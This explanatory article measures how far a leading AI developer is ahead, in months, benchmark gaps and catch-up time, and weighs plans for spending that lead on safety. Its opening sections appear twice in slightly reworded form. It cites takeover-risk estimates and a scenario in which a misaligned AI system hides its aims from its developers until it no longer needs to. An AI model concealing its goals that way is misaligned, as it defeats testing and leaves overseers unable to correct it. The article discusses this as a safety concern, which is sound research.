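# Defining and measuring a frontier AI developer's lead as a margin for safety

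## What it means to spend a lead on safety

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems, and at any given moment one of them is ahead. Some researchers who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI have made plans that rely on this lead. In these plans, the company that is ahead (the leader) stops making its systems more capable, or slows down a great deal, while its rivals (the followers) continue. It uses the time for safety work, such as looking for hidden faults in its systems and finding ways to make them pursue what their makers intend (alignment), and resumes before the nearest follower catches up. People call this spending the lead, or burning it. A country can try the same thing. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* include extending the American lead over China to gain time for managing risks.

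Spending a lead on safety is attractive because the leader needs nobody else's consent. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes the usual objection to slowing down alone, which is that China would continue its own research and gain a dangerous advantage. That objection is much weaker if the leader can stop for a while and still be in front when it resumes. The size of the lead therefore determines how much caution a developer or a country can exercise without a treaty before falling behind.

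*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how extra time could improve safety when two countries are rivals. In the model, danger comes from using a powerful system month after month and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research builds knowledge that lowers both dangers and continues to protect later, stronger systems. A leader that pauses therefore reaches each later level of capability knowing more about safety than it otherwise would. But it also spends longer exposed to the risk from its current system, and which effect is larger depends on the model's parameter values.

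With Gan's numbers, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% when both countries race and 29% when the leader alone pauses for a year of safety research. But Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario, and took several from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. He also assumes that the danger ends for both countries once either finishes the race. The result that a pause lowers the risk is therefore more useful than the 29% figure.

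### Burning a lead, and choosing to spend one

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote an early version of the idea in July 2017. His *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* is about an imaginary team, DeepAI, that has rushed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and reason across most fields. The system is not yet dangerous, but the team rightly believes it could have the system improving itself within a year if it abandoned caution. Soares asks what the team might discover that would make it lose its lead by forcing it to stop and redesign, recode or retrain large parts of the system.

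Soares's list has seventeen entries. In the first, the team wants alarms that go off when the system thinks a forbidden kind of thought, but it can't tell the system's thoughts apart well enough to attach an alarm to any of them. In another, the team wants the system to ask its operators questions at key moments, but it asks far too many or far too few. In a third, the system is easy to trick or blackmail, so the team can't release it as planned into a world full of people who would try. Soares estimates that fixing this would take "many months of effort", and he gives similar estimates for making the system more transparent or splitting it into separable parts. He argues that a team must find the cause of a fault as well as notice it, because a team that only removes symptoms will eventually silence its own detectors and still have an unsafe system.

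In this story, the developer has to spend months of its lead repairing a system that turns out to be unfit for use. A team with no months to spare has to choose between using a system it knows is faulty and letting a less careful rival get there first. Soares doesn't total the time the repairs would take, but according to a note accompanying the list, the developer needs "more than a year of lead time", including any lead from ideas it has kept to itself.

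Soares later warned that he thought the list too narrow, since it held the first things that came to one person's mind on one day. More seriously, he expects the real trouble to come earlier, when a team sees something murderous in its system's reasoning and has no idea how to change it. If he is right, the length of the lead matters much less, because extra months only help a team that knows how to use them.

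In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, sorts possible futures by how much political will there is to act, and gives a length of time for the more hopeful ones. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years of careful development. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years for safety work. Plan C relies on a leading company alone, which uses a lead of two to nine months to reach the point where it can hand the remaining work to AI systems that it has some reason to trust. Greenblatt expects that handover to be fast and possibly "janky". In Plan D, a small team works inside a company that mostly doesn't share its worries, using whatever computing power it can get. Plan E involves almost no effort. He puts the risk that AI systems seize control at 7% under Plan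 A and 75% under Plan E.

Only Plans B and C spend a lead. Plan A replaces the lead with an agreement, and under Plan D nobody with authority is willing to spend it. The range in Plan C is wide, since two months might cover one round of repairs from Soares's list, while nine could cover several.

Greenblatt also co-wrote AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* with five others. This July 2026 scenario recommends that the United States and China slow down together, with verification. It reuses the letters A to D for slightly different plans, and its Plan C is titled "Burn the Lead". In the retelling by Hamamoto (2026), *What Is AI 2040?*, the president tries for an international deal, which fails because neither side will accept the other's terms for inspection. The leading American company reluctantly pauses when it is about to fully automate its own research. Its competitors catch up, and China narrows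 the gap. The companies then tell the president that they can give 20% of their computing power to safety and still move faster than China, and the race resumes.

Eli Lifland, another co-author, estimated how each plan would turn out if a government attempted it from early 2029. The table compares his median estimates, as Hamamoto reports them, with Greenblatt's earlier figures. "Takeoff" here means the period between an AI that automates coding and one that could take over from humans.

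| Plan | Time for safety work, Greenblatt | Length of takeoff, Lifland | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: international slowdown | about 10 years | about 6 years | 72% |
| B: government widens the lead | 1–3 years | about 2–3 years | 50% |
| C: leading company spends its lead | 2–9 months | about 1.1 years | 40% |
| D: race, with a little safety work | no set period | about 1 year | 25% |

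Lifland has little confidence in the precise numbers, and I would not rely on small differences between them, but Plans C and D are still interesting to compare.

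## What it means to spend a lead on safety

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems, and at any given moment one of them is ahead. Some researchers who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI have made plans in which this company (the leader) stops making its systems more capable, or slows down a great deal, while its rivals (the followers) continue. The leader uses the time for safety work, such as looking for hidden faults in its systems and finding ways to make them pursue what their makers intend (alignment), and resumes development before the nearest follower catches up. People call this spending the lead, or burning it. A country can try the same thing. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes extending the American lead over China to buy time for managing risks.

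Spending a lead on safety is attractive because the leader needs nobody else's consent. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes the usual objection to slowing down alone, which is that China would continue its research and gain a dangerous advantage. That objection is much weaker if the leader can pause and still be ahead when it resumes. The size of the lead therefore determines how cautious a developer or country can be without a treaty and still stay ahead.

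*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of two rival countries to show why extra time could help. In the model, danger comes both from using a powerful system month after month and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers both dangers, and that knowledge also protects later, stronger systems. A leader that stops training stronger systems therefore knows more when it reaches each later level of capability than it otherwise would. But it also spends longer exposed to the risk of using its current system, and which effect is larger depends on the model's parameter values.

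With Gan's numbers, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% when both countries race and 29% when the leader alone pauses for a year of safety research. But Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario, and took several from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. He also assumes that the danger ends for both countries once either finishes the race. The direction of the effect therefore deserves more weight than the 29% figure.

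### Burning a lead, and choosing to spend one

An early version of the idea appears in *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, which Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in July 2017. Soares imagines a team, DeepAI, that has rushed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and reason across most fields. The system is not yet dangerous, but the team rightly believes it could have the system improving itself within a year if it abandoned caution. Soares asks what the team might discover that would force it to stop and redesign, recode or retrain large parts of the system.

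Soares's list has seventeen entries. In the first, the team wants alarms that go off when the system thinks a forbidden kind of thought, but it can't tell the system's thoughts apart well enough to attach an alarm to any of them. In another, the team wants the system to ask its operators questions at key moments, and it asks far too many or far too few. In a third, the system is easy to trick or blackmail, which is a problem if the team plans to put it where hostile people can reach it. Soares estimates that fixing this would take "many months of effort", and he gives similar estimates for making the system more transparent or splitting it into separable parts. He argues that a team must find the cause of each fault it notices, because removing only the symptoms will eventually stop the detectors from going off while the system remains unsafe.

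In this scenario, the developer has to spend months of its lead on repairs because the system turns out to be unfit for use. A team with no months to spare would have to choose between using a system it knows is faulty and letting a less careful rival get there first. Soares doesn't add up the time needed for the repairs, but a note accompanying the list gives the requirement as "more than a year of lead time", counting ideas the developer has kept to itself.

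Soares later added some caveats. He thinks the list is too narrow, since it consists of the first things that came to one person's mind on one day. More seriously, he expects the main trouble to come earlier, when a team glimpses something murderous in its system's reasoning and has no idea how to change it. If he is right, the length of the lead matters much less, because extra months only help a team that knows how to use them.

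In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, sorts possible futures by political will, meaning how much anyone in power is prepared to do, and gives a length of time for the first three. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years of careful development. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years for safety work. Plan C relies only on a leading company, which uses a lead of two to nine months to reach the point where it can hand the remaining work to AI systems. Greenblatt expects that handover to be fast and possibly "janky". In Plan D, a small team works with limited computing power inside a company that mostly doesn't share its worries. In Plan E, there is almost no safety effort. Greenblatt puts the risk that AI systems seize control at 7% under Plan A and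 75% under Plan E.

Plans B and C involve spending a lead, whereas Plan A replaces the lead with an agreement, and under Plan D hardly anyone with authority wants to spend it. Plan C's range is two to nine months. Two months might not be enough for even one large repair from Soares's list, while nine could be enough for one or two.

Greenblatt also co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that recommends a joint, verified slowdown by the United States and China. It reuses the letters A to D for slightly different plans, and its Plan C is titled "Burn the Lead". *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarizes how that plan unfolds. The US president seeks an international deal, but it fails because China insists on checking compliance itself and the US won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. The leading American company reluctantly pauses when it is about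 to fully automate AI research. Its competitors catch up and China narrows the gap. The companies then tell the president that they can give 20% of their computing power to safety and still move faster than China, and the race resumes.

Eli Lifland, another co-author, estimated how each plan would turn out if the US attempted it starting in early 2029. The table shows his median estimates, as Hamamoto reports them, beside Greenblatt's earlier figures. "Takeoff" here means the period from an AI that automates coding to one that could take over from humans.

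| Plan | Time for safety work, Greenblatt | Length of takeoff, Lifland | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: international slowdown | about 10 years | about 6 years | 72% |
| B: government widens the lead | 1–3 years | about 2–3 years | 50% |
| C: leading company spends its lead | 2–9 months | about 1.1 years | 40% |
| D: little will to slow down | no set period | about 1 year | 25% |

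Lifland has little confidence in the precise numbers. In the estimates for Plans C and D, spending the lead lengthens the takeoff by only a tenth of a year, about five weeks, but raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 15 percentage points. Presumably much of that gain comes from how the leader uses its staff and computing power, and rather little from the extra time.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, argues in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a lead of a few months is probably too short. A capable system with bad aims might realize that its developers would object and hide those aims until it no longer needed to, so developers can't count on finding the fault in testing and patching it. He also expects several halts on the way to superintelligence, which together would add up to a long delay, since some would mean restarting a training run with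 a different design. Safety features may themselves take extra time. He guesses that the work takes more than a year, and that a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the research. Someone who expects AI systems to do most of that research, and to do it honestly, could accept all of this and still think that a short lead helps a lot.

### Lag, gap and catch-up time

"Six months ahead" can mean different things, and these meanings diverge as soon as the leader stops advancing. On an invented capability scale, the leader scores 100 points in January and 130 in July, while the follower reaches 100 only in July. The calendar lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current capability, here six months. The capability gap is the difference between their scores at one moment, here 30 points in July. Catch-up time is how long the leader could stop advancing and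 still be ahead.

The catch-up time depends on how fast the follower improves, so neither the lag nor the gap determines it alone. If the follower gains 5 points a month, as the leader did, it catches up in six months. If it averages 2.5 points a month, it takes a year, and if it averages 7.5, it takes four months.

A follower might well slow down as it gets closer. Part of its progress comes from the leader's work, through published methods or copying (diffusion), and there is less left to copy once the leader has stopped. It might also speed up, because it has acquired more chips or because its own AI systems have become good enough to help with research. Gan gives an example of each. In his main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to reach a leader that has stopped. If the same follower has as much computing power as the leader, it needs 4.4 months. Gan took the 12-month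 figure from the AI Futures Project and fitted his model to it, and the fitted model then produced the 4.4-month figure. Neither figure was measured from a real pair of rivals.

The safety margin is only the part of the catch-up time that a leader can devote to safety work and still be ahead when it resumes training. If a leader has twelve months of catch-up time and needs two months to restart its training runs, its safety margin is at most ten months, and less if it wants to resume with some of its lead intact.

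### What a lead must be to serve as a margin

To spend a lead on safety, a developer has to be able to convert it into delay. A lead in chips or test scores therefore means little until it is expressed as the number of months the developer could pause before rivals caught up. The developer also has to be willing to pause. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research worries that too much planning assumes a responsible developer with a substantial lead. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes a company where ten employees take the danger seriously and have perhaps 3% of the computing power, a figure several commenters thought generous. Shlegeris finds it quite plausible that a clear leader would look like this. Such a company could be two years ahead and still have no safety margin, because the ten employees couldn't make it pause.

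The leader must also know the size of its lead while it is deciding, which is difficult because a developer can test its own best system but sees mostly what its rivals choose to release. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay argued that followers have the same problem. A company that might be willing to yield to a rival far ahead of it could hardly tell that the rival was far ahead, since each keeps important information private. *Please don't win the AI race* presents a thought experiment in which China leads, and its public models look about six months better than America's, but the true distance is "painfully unclear". A leader that underestimates its lead resumes early and loses time it could have given to safety, whereas one that overestimates it may find out during its pause that it has become the follower.

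A lead also has to last while the developer spends it on safety. A thief who copies the leader's model can wipe out the lead in a day, which is why the note accompanying Soares's list specifies strong secrecy and security as well as a one-year lead. If the leader pauses research but keeps selling access to its best model, a follower can also use distillation, training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. However, Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's view that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the US would slow China too. If so, a lead lasts longer while it is being spent than the calendar lag suggests, by an amount that depends on how fast the follower can advance with nothing new to copy.

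Catch-up time is hard to observe because it describes what would happen if the leader stopped. People instead infer it from one of five alternative measures.

- Calendar months give the time between the leader's reaching some level of capability and the follower's reaching it, usually judged by release dates. The follower in such comparisons is often the best open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run it.
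- Measured capability is the difference in scores at one moment on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a rule for marking the answers.
- Effective compute starts from training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, and multiplies it by the efficiency of the algorithms. A developer that gets the same result from half the calculation counts as having twice as much.
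- Compute stock is the chips, data centres and electric power that a developer or country has available, and so bears on what it could train next.
- Unreleased internal capability is what a developer has in house and has not yet shown to anyone outside. A leader that keeps its best model back for four months is four months further ahead than release dates suggest, unless its followers are holding theirs back too.

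## The lead as calendar months

People nearly always state a developer's lead in months. The best argument for doing so is that the safety work a lead is meant to allow time for also takes months. Soares expects some of his repairs to take many months each, and Greenblatt's Plan C depends on having two to nine months. A developer with a six-month lead can easily see that it has time for one four-month repair but not two.

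Much of this time is also hard to shorten with more money or hardware. A company can run ten thousand copies of a test at once, but people still have to read the odd results, argue over what caused them, design a follow-up experiment and wait for it. Outside reviewers have to get access and write up what they find. Even a fairly standard evaluation takes a government testing body, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a few weeks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the Chinese company Z.ai released the model. In that time, CAISI measured what GLM-5.2 could do and how easily people could misuse or hijack it. Finding the cause of a fault and repairing it would have taken longer.

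Measuring the lead in months also has a practical advantage because release dates are public and exact, while test scores contain error. However, a developer may have had a capability for some time before it released anything.

### Computing a lag from scores and dates

A follower's lag on a test is the time between the date the leader first scored at least as high as the follower and the date of the follower's score. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) expresses this as D − T, where D is the follower's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached the follower's score.

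The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organization Epoch AI, suits this calculation. It combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, on a scale where OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. If a follower reached exactly 150 on 23 April 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, its lag would be 8.5 months, because GPT-5 came out 259 days earlier, on 7 August 2025.

A shortcut is to divide the difference in scores by the recent rate of progress. In Epoch's table from May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.35, which is 9.35 points above the imaginary follower. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, and at that rate a gain of 9.35 points takes 7.5 months. This is a month less than the lead calculated from the dates, because progress from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro was a little slower than the trend, at about 13 points a year.

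By the short cut, an error of 2 points in the scores moves the lag by 1.6 months, and errors of that size are quite possible. Epoch's interval for GPT-5 runs from 146.4 to 157.6. Much of this uncertainty seems to affect all models alike, since Epoch's interval for the average difference between open and closed models is only four points wide, but four points still corresponds to more than three months of lag.

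Another problem is that developers release models in jumps, so the leader may never have had exactly the follower's score. On 7 April 2026, for example, Z.ai released GLM-5.1, which scores 149.94 on Epoch's index, just below GPT-5. That put the best open-weight model eight months behind. On 20 April the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.60, above GPT-5. The first American model to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so the lag fell to five months. A gain of less than two points had cut the lag by more than three months, although the leaders typically need only about six weeks to gain that much.

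scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, describes three ways of dealing with the jumps. One can compare the follower with the leader's next model above it, which gives 5.0 months for Kimi K2.6. One can use the next model below it, which gives 8.4 months. Or one can fit a smooth line through each side's releases and measure the distance between the lines, which is what scaling01 prefers. Smooth lines do stop a tenth of a point from deciding the answer. They are also slow to register a real change in either side's pace, so a leader watching for a rival's sudden advance would want the dates of individual models too.

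### Estimates of the lag

Epoch's main estimate compares open-weight and closed models between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each of those 148 days, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. To test significance, Epoch randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated all the scores each time. If the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, Epoch treated it as having caught up. By this measure, the average lag was four months.

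The rule counts uncertain cases in the follower's favor. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months. Six months is probably the better estimate, because the average difference in scores was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), which corresponds to a little over six months at the usual rate. The four-month figure is more useful to a leader that wants to know how close its rivals could plausibly be. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated the average lag since January 2023 at three months, or about 7 points.

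Epoch AI has also compared countries, and found that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, while Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. This is longer than the three-month figure partly because the two comparisons include different followers. Meta's open-weight Llama models count in Epoch's open-model comparison but not among the Chinese models here, and before mid-2024 Chinese models were much further behind the frontier than the best open-weight models were. For planning, the range is more important than the average, because a government that counted on seven months could have had only four.

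CAISI's estimates come from the US government. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate the leading Chinese models. CAISI treats models like students who sit the same exams. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI (2026) fitted this formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5 and therefore about eight months behind. On CAISI's scale DeepSeek's model scored 800, give or take 28, while OpenAI's newest model at the time, GPT-5.5,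 scored 1260.

NIST describes CAISI as part of its effort to advance American leadership in AI, so a reader might wonder whether CAISI chose tests that make China look bad. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it had the results, which rules out picking the tests that DeepSeek failed. The set could still have favoured American models from the start, but CAISI published the score on each benchmark, so readers can leave out any they object to.

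Two months later, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of six months. The difference between eight months and six is probably within the error of the method, so it is doubtful that Chinese developers gained two months on the Americans in less than eight weeks. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both took eight of the tests, and their scores were within about two points of each other on seven of them. On the eighth, a cyber test, GLM-5.2 scored seven points higher. The later assessment also lists no test of abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek's model had been weak. A small improvement and a different mix of tests were apparently enough to change the matching American model to one released four months later.

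Both figures give a follower's lag on the day it releases a model, when the lag is smallest. The lag then grows by a day each day until the follower's next release, which is why Epoch averages over every day in its period. Averaging the same way would make CAISI's figures somewhat larger. CAISI (2025) also found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but behind the leading American ones. In Epoch's table it scores 145.60, below OpenAI's o3, which was released more than six and a half months earlier.

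Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, produced the widest disagreement. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports a claim by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute that the gap had shrunk to a couple of weeks. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) offers some support, reporting that K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking of Arena, a site where users vote on which of two answers they prefer. In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer thezvi put K3 at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a median guess of six. He suspected that it did better on benchmarks than in practical use. He also wrote that "the months are denser now", meaning that each month of lag represented more progress than before. On cyber tasks, the UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI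 Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 well below the newest leading models.

The evidence since then mostly supports the longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a September 2026 test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, on which open-weight models were about seven months behind. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from late 2026, reports that the best Chinese models matched the American models of six and a half months earlier across dozens of tests. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a lower estimate from Mozilla in September, of three to six months for open-weight models. A lag of six or seven months seems a fair central estimate for the best released Chinese models at the end of 2026, but it could easily be wrong by two months in either direction.

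### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tests affects the measured lead the most. On some benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro was about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro lagged by eight months. The table gives some of CAISI's scores as the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
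|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (school competition mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber security challenges) | 71 | 46 | 32 |

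On the last three rows, DeepSeek's model is 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 and much further behind GPT-5.5. It appears to have caught up with Opus 4.6 on the mathematics and science rows, but all three models score at least 90% there, so those tests can't distinguish them well.

Two of those three benchmarks, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, use tasks that the public can't see. This matters because a developer can train on public test questions, by accident or on purpose, or keep adjusting its model until it does well on them. Epoch says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively to the public ones, and warns that its estimate may be too low as a result. But secrecy can't explain the whole pattern, because DeepSeek's model also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. Presumably DeepSeek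 had put less work into cyber security or had not tuned its model to that test.

GLM-5.2 gives a cleaner comparison because two sources measured its lag from the same release date. Using a composite index from the company Artificial Analysis, yaroslavvb calculated that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a model only 3.4 months older. CAISI matched it with GPT-5.2, which gave a lag of six months. Z.ai described the model as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI tested that claim on PortBench, a private benchmark it had built, and GLM-5.2 solved 42% of the tasks while Opus 4.8 solved 61%. For a leader deciding how long it can pause, the results on unseen tasks deserve more weight, because what matters is whether the follower can do new work.

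Estimates also differ in which model they take to represent each side, since most developers sell several at once. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) studies how far the models tested in academic papers fall short of the best available. It separates temporal lag, which arises when the tested model is old, from tier lag, which arises when researchers test a weaker model although its developer had released a stronger one at about the same time. Confusing the two can also distort estimates of a developer's lead. GPT-5.5 scores 158.22 on Epoch's index and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.35, so treating the ordinary version as the leading model shortens the measured lead by nearly a month.

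Test settings have a similar effect. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. Moonshot ran all its published tests of Kimi K3 at maximum effort, and thezvi points out that this typically let K3 generate far more text per task than its American rivals did in similar tests.

Some published gaps measure differences in test scores rather than time. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports an October 2026 estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese models were only 3% behind, down from 15% earlier in the year. The 3% figure comes from LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Converting this gap to months would require knowing when an American model first scored 81.1. If LiveBench scores rise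 slowly near the top, a 3% gap could represent half a year.

### Why a lag is a poor forecast

80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, as saying that the US is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts". This treats the lag as the time China would need to catch up if the US stopped. But catch-up time depends on how fast the follower advances from now on, and a lag only measures how long the follower took to reach a level after the leader did.

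Epoch's scores for open-weight models show how misleading the countdown can be. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a score of 150, the best open-weight model in Epoch's table was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 145.81. Open-weight developers took eight months to gain about four points, when GLM-5.1 nearly matched GPT-5 in April 2026. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro, which scores 157.73, so they were still nearly eight points behind. At the same pace, closing that gap would take 15 months.

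Kimi K2.6 came out 13 days after GLM-5.1 and gained 1.7 points. At that rate, open-weight developers would have reached GPT-5.4 Pro's level in about seven weeks, but 13 days is too short a period to extrapolate from, and a straight line through the previous eight months isn't much safer. GLM-5.1's lag was eight months on the day it came out, but an observer couldn't have told from that number whether open-weight developers would reach GPT-5.4 Pro's level in two months or in more than a year.

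A forecast of the lead depends on what has driven the follower's progress and whether that will continue. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher told a congressional committee that Chinese models were behind by "several months or more". He thought they had stayed that close through a combination of more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad, distillation and other factors. Some of these could disappear quickly. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that the US had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and that American developers were making their models harder to distil. It suggested that the lag could grow to nine months as a result. Other sources of progress may strengthen. DeepSeek, for example, is already moving its work to Chinese-made Huawei chips, which the American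 rental rules don't affect. A lag measured before these changes mostly reflects the help the follower had at the time.

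## The lead as a gap in measured capability

A calendar lag does not reflect the leader's latest advance. If the leader releases a far stronger model tomorrow, the capability gap widens immediately, but the lag stays the same even though the follower now has much further to go.

The danger a system poses and the advantage it gives its owner also depend on what it can do rather than on when its maker built it. Two results on browser security from late 2026 illustrate this. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying patches that hadn't yet reached users. OpenAI's September announcement of its new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes expert tests in which Astra, with its safeguards off, could use previously unknown flaws to run code of its choice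 in hardened browsers. A browser maker can limit the first kind of attack by delivering patches to users faster, but it has no patch for the second. The tests were different, so they don't prove that GLM 5.3 couldn't do what Astra did. Still, a government would learn more from a difference like this than from being told that one developer was five months behind another.

### What one unit means

The most familiar scale is the percentage of a benchmark's tasks that a model completes. How much capability a one-point gap represents depends on the tasks. In OpenAI's launch table, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash trails Astra by 0.7 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but by 38.8 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models do jobs by typing commands into a computer.

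On head-to-head rankings such as Arena's, the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often people will prefer one model's answers to the other's. By the usual formula, a model 100 points ahead wins about 64% of the time, and one 200 points ahead wins about 76%. If people mostly ask easy questions, they may prefer the stronger model's answers only slightly more than half the time, so the rating gap can be small even when that model can do much more.

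A point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is easiest to understand as an amount of time, because it doesn't correspond to any particular task. At the recent rate of progress, the best score rises by one point about every three and a half weeks.

Time horizons have a more concrete unit, the time a task takes a person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times people on a large set of tasks and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the estimated length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so it makes sense to count the gap in doublings. If the leader's horizon is eight hours and the follower's is two, the leader is two doublings ahead.

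How many months a gap of two doublings represents depends on the doubling time. METR's figures from January 2026 give 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for METR's original chart. The same gap between two models is therefore about six, 13 or eight months, respectively. The longest estimate gives the leader time for three four-month repairs, and the shortest gives time for only one. If the leader stopped, the relevant rate would be the follower's own, which may differ from all three.

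A newer method expresses the gap in working hours. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People using Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is close to what a developer planning safety research would want to know. But the study was a pilot with a single task, and because both models came from Anthropic, it doesn't measure one developer's lead over another.

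### OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026

In early September 2026, the strongest released models from OpenAI and Anthropic were GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI published results for both when it launched GPT-6 Astra. Lee compared the two models on Epoch's index in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own tests.

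| Measure | Who published the scores | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Lee | 166 | 164 |
| The same index, software engineering only | Lee | 164 | 167 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | OpenAI | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions in many fields) | OpenAI | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | OpenAI | 57.9% | 55.8% |
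| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Artificial Analysis | 59% | 52% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version 4.1.1 | OpenAI | 61.2 | 65.7 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 9 September | Artificial Analysis | 53 | 53 |

OpenAI is about ten points ahead on FrontierMath, but Anthropic is eight points ahead on Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI had no commercial reason to publish results on which a competitor beat it, so those results are fairly credible. Artificial Analysis also found OpenAI ahead on Terminal-Bench when it ran the test itself.

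Smaller differences were less consistent across evaluations. On the coding test DeepSWE, OpenAI's table puts Astra ahead of the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 74.1% to 72.7%, but Artificial Analysis found the older model ahead by 72% to 68%. A margin of a point or two on one coding test is therefore weak evidence about who leads.

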